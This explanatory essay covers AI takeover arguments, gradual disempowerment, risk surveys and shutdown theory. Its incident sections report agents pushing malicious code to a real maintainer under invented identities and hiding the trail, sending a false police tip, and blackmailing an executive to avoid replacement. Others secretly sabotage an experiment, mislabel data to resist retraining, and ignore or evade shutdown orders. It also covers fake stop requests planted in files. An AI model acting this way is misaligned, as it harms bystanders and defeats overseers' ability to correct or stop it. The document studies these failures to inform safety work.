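In the book's takeover story, as Kraus summarizes it, an AI called Sable slips past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it unwatched. It gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and eventually covers the Earth in power plants. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus in December 2025 called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. He found it implausible that a world with such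 a system would have no meaningful AI regulation and that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing. Eleven months later, AI produced a proof of the hypothesis, sooner than many readers would have guessed. Kraus was right to the extent that Europe's AI Act is in force and frontier companies do test their models.

Grace doubts that intelligence turns into power so easily. She argues that most human power comes from a shared stock of knowledge and tools, and that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than a person therefore has no obvious way to out-invent a civilization. This argument is weaker if the system can be copied, because a million copies working together resemble a civilization more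 than a single genius. Grace acknowledges this and says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends.

Collier thinks the book relies on an idea it barely defends, a "fast takeoff" in which AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it. A fast takeoff would give developers only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, with no chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas more continuous progress would give them many attempts and let them apply what they learn from today's systems to later ones. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier doesn't accept this, and it is hard to see how the book's certainty could be justified without assuming one. The philosopher Will MacAskill, commenting on the forum post *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that once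 AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring as much progress as three to five years do at the current rate. He gives a 10–20% probability to much larger jumps.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit, because if a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning, plotting and inventing weapons, it would be surprising if it lost. The question is then whether anyone will build one. But most of the book's critics object more to its certainty than to its warning. In a discussion of the post *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote that she would have agreed with a book claiming an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone dies.

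### Losing influence without a takeover

Grace's last objection is that the argument for catastrophe would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and have far more power than any individual, yet they haven't destroyed the world. One explanation she considers is that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI replaced those people.

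The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and that this isn't automatic. People steer these systems on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work to run. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A shopper has money for coffee mainly because somebody needs her work.

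If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one task after another, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't, so even reluctant managers will hand over more decisions. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves if some of them come to control money. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like good news. People might stay rich while their share of the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI bids land and energy away from people until they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms.

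The state's incentives change in a similar way. Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, their labour and their willingness to serve as soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order. That need has pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government spends 100 units on a child's schooling and later collects 150 in extra taxes. It gains even if it cares nothing for the child. If AI takes the job she would have done and the extra taxes fall to 20, the government loses 80. It will still pay for her schooling if voters can make it, or if it cares enough about her. If schooling is worth 200 units to her, caring enough means giving her welfare a weight above 0.4 relative to the government's own budget.

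Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and are less answerable to citizens because they don't need their taxes. This is their best historical evidence, but it supports a tendency more than a law. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was already one before it found oil. Rentier states are also an imperfect comparison for AI, since even they need human soldiers and clerks.

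People would have reason to resist this, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual accounts partly for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Millions of newly unemployed voters could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the systems people would use to resist are themselves changing. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. A government with AI surveillance may also be able to stop a protest before it starts. These arguments don't show that resistance would fail, but they suggest that people would have more leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

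Gradual loss of control fits the claim that AI would treat people as an inconvenience much better than Skynet does. Skynet strikes at a particular moment, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. In the formula for the five stances, some firms and governments may always have given people's welfare little weight. People did well because they had a large positive effect on G, the institution's own goal. As AI replaces them, that effect shrinks until they are mostly an expense. Kulveit and colleagues write that in the extreme case a state might see its people as "potential threats or inconveniences to be managed". However, it is the institutions that treat people this way, and every AI system inside them could be doing exactly what its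 owner asked.

### How likely do people think it is?

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused its wording and compared the researchers' answers with those of a Harvard audience. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to chatbots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about a much smaller disaster.

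| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience before a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same question, about "unimpeded" AI | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models from 33 developers, 2026 | The same question as the researchers | Median 10% |
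| Will MacAskill, after the book came out in 2025 | How high is the existential risk from AI takeover? | "High, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same question as the expert panel | Median 70% |

The gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience largely reflects who goes to an evening event on AI risk. The language models' answers are much closer together than the human experts' are, but the models learned from much the same text, so the 241 models' answers aren't independent. The last two rows show how much the threshold matters. Most forecasters expect a serious AI disaster by 2050, but a disaster that kills 50 people could happen while humans remain firmly in charge.

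Famous individuals' estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI vary so much that they are hard to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by the word. It gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives it as 50%. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. By December, models were already often finishing tasks of that length, though perhaps not with that reliability.

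The question the researchers answered covers gradual disempowerment, a slow and permanent loss of influence, as well as an attack. Their 5% is therefore, if anything, an upper limit on the chance the median researcher would give to a sudden, Skynet-style takeover that ended in disaster.

### What each conclusion depends on

| Conclusion | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| A machine turns on people out of hatred or a wish to rule | Training gives it such a motive, which intelligence alone would not |
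| An indifferent machine seizes power suddenly | It pursues long-term goals persistently, gives people's interests almost no weight, and finds fighting cheaper than working around people; it also gains ability faster than people can respond, or already runs weapons and infrastructure |
| Building a superintelligence almost certainly kills everyone | All the conditions for a sudden seizure of power hold, and no lesson from weaker systems carries over in time |
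| People gradually lose influence | AI replaces most human work, institutions respond mainly to those they depend on, and voters don't step in early enough |
| AI remains a normal technology | The limits outside AI systems hold, even if AI speeds up its own development |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, which would make a sudden takeover much less likely but would do very little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Likewise, if developers solved alignment, so that every system did what its owner intended, they would remove most of the risk of a machine seizing power for itself. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes could use those obedient systems to manage without its citizens.

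## Do today's AI systems treat people as obstacles?

Since the summer of 2026, testers and developers have published records of AI agents treating people badly while working to finish a task. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### The maintainer who refused

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it challenged seven models to hack into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with the developers' misuse filters switched off, and the agents had real internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners.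 The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It looked up the project's maintainers, submitted malicious code, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting another identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

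Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete a hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made harder by leading the agent to think no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Of the five stances described earlier, this is closest to treating people as an inconvenience. The maintainer posed no danger to the agent and only had to click "approve".

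### What the replays found

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI (2026) tried to work out why the model had done this. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. They repeatedly rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, yet it went ahead when the researchers let it continue.

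In its written reasoning, the model often justified the attack by concluding that the target was simulated. Its faulty arguments about whether the target was real all favored this conclusion, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced errors in both directions. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. Its researchers restarted the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The difference between models shows that the situation alone didn't force the attack. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic, since AISI had already found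 in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In these replays, the researchers presumably didn't let the model attack a real person again, so a model that doubted the rewritten summary would have been right. The replays also began when Mythos 5 was already well into the episode, so the 83% doesn't measure how often an agent would start behaving this way. The original figure, nine runs in 43, is the better guide to that, but it applies only to a hacking test with the filters off.

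### Other people affected

Anthropic reported four more incidents in September, all from hacking exercises. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it worked out that the accounts were real. It carried on in most replays, so it may have stopped only by chance. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, although most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

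Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip without hacking anything. In July, Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model claimed to have seen somebody near the scene who matched a suspect description, though the page contained no such description. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's instructions prohibited creating accounts and making purchases but did not mention submitting forms, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police*. The police learned of the tip more than two months later and called the delay "unacceptable".

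Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That fits a second case in the report, in which the model should have stopped just before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. It fits the false tip less well, because nobody, including the victim's family, was in the model's way. That example is closer to indifference.

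Outside of testing, an agent running on the OpenClaw software proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. A human maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, treat this as a real-world warning sign. It is one anecdote, but it shows that such behavior doesn't happen only when testers switch the filters off and ask a model to hack something.

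### The executive who meant to replace the AI

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an earlier study from Anthropic, tested whether models would harm a person who stood in the way of their goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email and told them to pursue harmless business goals. Each model then read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and several rival models did so in around 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in an overheating server room, and most of the models cancelled the alarm that would have saved him. An explicit instruction not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

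The executive is a threat to the system, so this case resembles Skynet more than the anthill. But some models also acted against him when he only intended to take the company in a direction that conflicted with their goal. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how they would behave in an office. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post about the study, proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that researchers can compare such scenarios with the instructions businesses actually write.

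According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has since traced the behaviour partly to its training text, including fiction that portrays AI as deceptive and bent on preserving itself. If that is right, the Terminator films may have contributed slightly to the problem, and the behaviour would be easier to fix than a deep drive for survival would be. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

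Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in models from six developers, using fictional workplaces. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead hears the objection twice, restricts the assistant's posting rights and tells it the decision is final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the lead, who would probably restart it. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most sometimes overrode the lead and told the team.

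In another scenario, the people in the way were the investors of a founder winding up his company. The founder asks the assistant to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An assistant that complies is obeying the founder at the investors' expense, like the engineer who floods the anthill for the power company. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 secretly warned the investors.

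Models sometimes override one person out of apparent concern for others. The same researchers asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when the prompt said that an accurate label would train such refusals away, and 3% of the time when the prompt reversed that consequence. A system like this gives weight to people, or at least to a moral rule about them, but treats its operator as an obstacle. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, using scenarios fitted to particular models, so their rates show that a behaviour recurs but give little indication of how common it is.

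### How models weigh people against AI

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how much weight models give to people. They gave models many pairs of outcomes and recorded which one the models preferred. They assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then found the values of μ and σ that best fitted the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and lives in some countries well above lives in others.

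A modest difference in how a model answers can produce a ratio between lives that sounds alarming, such as about ten American lives for one Japanese life in one comparison. The ratios come from a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, U(N) = a ln N + b. If two nationalities have the same a, a tenfold ratio requires a gap in b of only 2.3a, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

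Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such preferences are stable. They found that models' answers to questions about values shifted with small changes in presentation. When they revisited the ranking of nationalities and let the model call two outcomes equal, the ranking largely disappeared. A forced choice makes a model express a preference even if it has none. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 often called the attack harmful and attacked anyway, so a model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what it does during a long task.

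Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested models' choices rather than asking about their values. They showed models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The models favoured the machine-written version more strongly than human raters did. This could reflect a preference for a familiar style rather than an attitude to people. But if a company used such a model to sort job applications, applicants who wrote their own letters would lose out, and the company might never notice.

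### Disregard, pressure to finish, or belief in a test?

There are three main explanations for what happened to the maintainer. The system may give strangers almost no weight, its training may have made finishing the task matter too much, or it may have taken the whole thing for a simulation in which nobody could be hurt. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why they are hard to separate. Suppose finishing is worth 100 units to the system, attacking a stranger raises its chance of finishing by 10 percentage points, and the attack does 50 units of harm. The system gives harm a weight w and acts as if there were a probability p that the stranger is real. It attacks if

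100 × 0.1 > 50 × w × p.

If the system gives no weight to harm to strangers (w = 0), it always attacks. With w at 0.5, it attacks if p is 0.1 and holds back if p is 0.9. But if training has raised the value of finishing to 1,000, it attacks even when w and p are both 1, although it then counts a unit of harm to a stranger as much as a unit of its own goal. One attack on one maintainer could therefore result from a low w, a low p or a high value placed on finishing.

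The most charitable explanation is that the models believed it was all a test. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this for its own incidents because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that judgement in September. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had responded to such signs several times by noting that its next step would work whether or not the setting was real. This suggests its belief that it was in a test depended on wanting to continue, in the behavioural sense of "wanting". But Mythos 5 did stop when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so the belief also mattered.

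Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. This makes the improvement in newer models harder to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how far the newer models were aware of being tested.

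Complete disregard for people doesn't fit the record well. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts that early in the AISI run, Mythos 5 ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote that the consequences were "genuine" and kept going. A system with no concern for people would have had no reason to rule anything out, unless it had only learned to produce such sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays hinting that nobody had authorised the attack. That is reassuring, but respect for permission is different from concern for the people whose records it deleted.

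Pressure to finish the task best explains this behaviour. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its exercise. The pressure may also distort models' reasoning in ordinary business tasks, since Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Most likely, these models give strangers some weight, but too little to outweigh a task they have learned to complete almost regardless of the consequences, and their reasoning then favours whatever lets them continue. Being given so little weight would have felt much like disregard to the maintainer.

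Better experiments could separate the explanations by changing one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change to the test | If the system disregards people | If pressure to finish drives it | If it believes nobody is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a harmless way to finish that is slightly slower | Still harms people to save time | Takes the harmless way | May still take the harmful way |
| Make the harm much worse and keep the task the same | No change | Attacks fall once the harm is large enough | No change |
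| Let it hand in unfinished work at no penalty | Attacks if it gains anything by finishing | Attacks fall sharply | Attacks if it gains anything by finishing |
| Prove that the people are real | No change | Little change | Attacks stop |

The harmless but slower route is the most informative of these, because it rules out the explanation that the model had no alternative. Proving that the people are real is the hardest, since testers can't ethically use real victims and a capable model may detect invented ones.

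Records of ordinary use would show how AI models treat real people when the models have less reason to suspect a test. Software maintainers turn down code from AI agents every day, so companies could count how often an agent accepts the refusal, asks again, or retaliates against the person who refused.

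## Why design control measures before more advanced systems arrive?

The maintainer in the July incident could refuse the malicious code but had no way to make the agent stop trying. A machine is easier to control if it has a reason to accept a person's refusal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of when it would. In the game, a machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or show the plan to a person and wait while she either approves the plan or switches the machine off. The machine's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure whether the plan would help her.

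Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does best by leaving her in charge of the switch, because she has information about the plan that it lacks.

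Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, she sometimes stops a good plan, which loses 6e on average, and sometimes allows a bad one, which loses 4e. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting without it only if e is below 0.4. That limit falls as the machine assigns a higher probability to its plan being good.

| Chance the plan is good, according to the machine | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The machine waits only if the person errs less than |
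|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% of the time |

In each row, the machine waits for a person only if she is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge. The surer the machine is, the more the person at the switch becomes an inconvenience, because waiting for her means a delay and some risk of a wrong answer. This happens even though the machine gives her welfare full weight.

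Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the machine decides who is unfit to use the switch, and an overconfident machine would exclude too many people.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the two kinds of mistake happen at different rates. For example, a cautious safety officer might never allow a bad plan but stop a share a of the good ones. With the original 60% plan, waiting for her is worth 6 − 6a to the machine, so it would go around her if she stopped more than two thirds of the good plans. People usually want a safety officer to lean towards caution, but the game counts every good plan she stops as an error.

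Higher stakes make a machine more willing to wait for human judgment. If a machine is 99% sure its plan is good, raising the harm a bad plan would do from 10 units to 100 raises the human error rate at which it would still wait from 1% to about 9%. This helps only if the machine estimates the harm accurately.

### Is doubt enough?

Designers might try to keep a machine obedient by making it very unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. In their game, the person is the machine's only source of information. If there were others, they note, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself whether to stop.

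*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and a machine that each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information sometimes makes the machine more likely to wait for the person's decision and sometimes less likely, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

A more basic objection is that a machine can be uncertain about how to achieve its goal without doubting the goal itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by complaining if it goes wrong. The machine would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

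The off-switch game is therefore close to a best case. If a machine pursues a goal of its own, a person's "no" gives it no information about that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from this case and treats human override as a hindrance to the machine whatever its goal, but accepts the off-switch game as an exception. It also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that even a machine trying to help an imperfect person can, if it has a good model of her, serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

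### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues asked whether the makers of a machine that isn't trying to serve anybody could add a working shutdown button. The button is a small test case for what they call "corrigibility". A corrigible system tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its makers, repairs broken safety devices or at least reports them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds other systems.

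Suppose a machine earns 100 points for finishing its task, and there is a 20% chance that its makers will press its shutdown button first. They promise it c points for shutting down if they do. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 80 + 0.2c points. If it disables the button, it gets 100, which is more whenever c is below 100. If it tricks its makers into pressing the button, it gets c, which is more whenever c is above 100. Only a reward of exactly 100 gives it no reason to interfere. If interfering takes effort, the reward doesn't have to be so exact. For example, if disabling the button used up 5 points' worth of work, any reward from 75 to 100 would be enough to keep the machine from interfering.

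If a machine gets too little reward for being switched off, it has a reason to guard itself against its makers. Soares and colleagues warn that too much reward could be just as dangerous, because the machine might deliberately cause harm to frighten people into switching it off.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) nonetheless discusses making shutdown the machine's main goal. A machine too weak to switch itself off would do the work people offered it as an alternative, while one strong enough to escape control would use that strength to switch itself off. Conitzer acknowledges that the machine might do so by blowing up the world, or might first release other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

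A reward that exactly compensates a machine for being shut down makes it indifferent to its shutdown button, but its makers want more than indifference. If the button breaks, an indifferent machine has no reason to repair it or tell anyone. *Human Control* (2023) makes this point, and also distinguishes a system's decision to obey from whether the system and any helper programs it has created actually shut down.

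In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about agents with fairly ordinary preferences, showing that the difficulty doesn't depend on points or on perfect calculation. Roughly, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. Agents that distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

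Patience can have a large effect. An agent that earns 1 unit a day and discounts the future by 10% a day values everything ahead of it at about 10 units. If it discounts by 1% a day, the same future is worth about 100. If there were a 20% chance that somebody would press the button tomorrow, the first agent would give up about 2 units today to prevent that, and the second about 20. Patience also makes an agent good at long projects, and AI companies are now trying to sell agents that can do them.

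Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that much about catastrophe follows from these results. He thinks they leave out the effect of a person asking the machine to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen if the machine continues, and a machine that cared at all about people would take it seriously. To get from the theorems to a disaster, one must also assume that the machine will be badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them.

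Thorstad makes a similar reply to Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. Their agent meets a new situation where shutting down is one option among many, and most of its possible goals favour something else. Thorstad compares this with finding an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't become more likely to steal the snake because they have never seen an albino one, or because they could do several other things with it.

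Thorstad is right that the theorems need these extra assumptions, and his point about learning fits modern AI better than the assumption he criticises. But the dog example works only if understanding a request leads to obeying it. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often recognised the harm and attacked anyway.

He also warns that solutions carry a "safety tax". Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Thorstad describes one of their test games, in which an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. If the short game offers one coin and the long game nine, an ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets nine. Cullen's agent presses it about half the time and averages five, and the gap grows with every coin added to the long game.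 The tax would be heaviest for a machine that decides for itself how long to work, and lighter for one whose user sets the deadline.

Another approach is to give obeying a shutdown order absolute priority over everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine's uncertainty isn't enough by itself. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales of value on which no amount of one good makes up for losing another, so no number of finished tasks would justify evading one shutdown. This approach also has a drawback, because a machine that followed the rule literally might put all its effort into reducing even a tiny chance of missing an order and never get any work done.

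### Do current models stop when told to?

The theorems describe ideal agents, but researchers can now tell a working agent to stop and see what it does. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that most of the problem came from unclear instructions and one model, and adds that the experiment was a single task in which nobody could be hurt.

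A larger test followed in October. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models how they would continue. They used 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to tell whether the request really came from the person in charge. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions and 3.6% on a second set of software tasks. On that second set, the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed in 11.7% of tests.

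The signature check mattered a great deal. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the test without it and had also hidden fake stop requests in files the agents read while working. These are the results for five of the models on the second set of software tasks.

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine request, with a signature check | Failed to obey a genuine request, without one | Obeyed a fake request, without a signature check |
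|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed their operators most readily also tended to stop when anyone planted a sentence in a file telling them to. Letting strangers stop a system is a weakness, and a hospital or a power company would have good reason not to buy such a system. The check is a fairly simple tool, and it removed much of the conflict between obeying operators and ignoring strangers for most of the models. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with it on this set of tasks.

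Some models also carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for about 61% of the failures in the recordings of developers' sessions. The models' stated reasons resemble the pressure to finish that best explained the July incident. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model said that the task came first. Kimi K3, told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

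The models on the two sets of software tasks only proposed commands, which didn't run, and most failures were cases of continuing harmless work. Nothing here suggests that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Even so, failure rates of 1% or 2% would add up for companies that run millions of agent sessions, so it would be unwise to make a system's willingness to stop the only safeguard.

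### Reasons to start early

Soares and colleagues wanted researchers to learn how to build correctable machines before anyone built one able to resist or deceive its makers. Bostrom's treacherous turn, the possibility that a system accepts correction only while it is weak, makes this more urgent. A common safety plan is to watch for dangerous abilities and shut a system down when they appear. Conitzer argues that by then it may be too late to keep the system from preventing its own shutdown.

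METR, a group that tests advanced models, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that nine companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protection or a halt. A threshold protects people only if the company sets it well below the point where a system could resist control and finds out in time that a system has crossed it.

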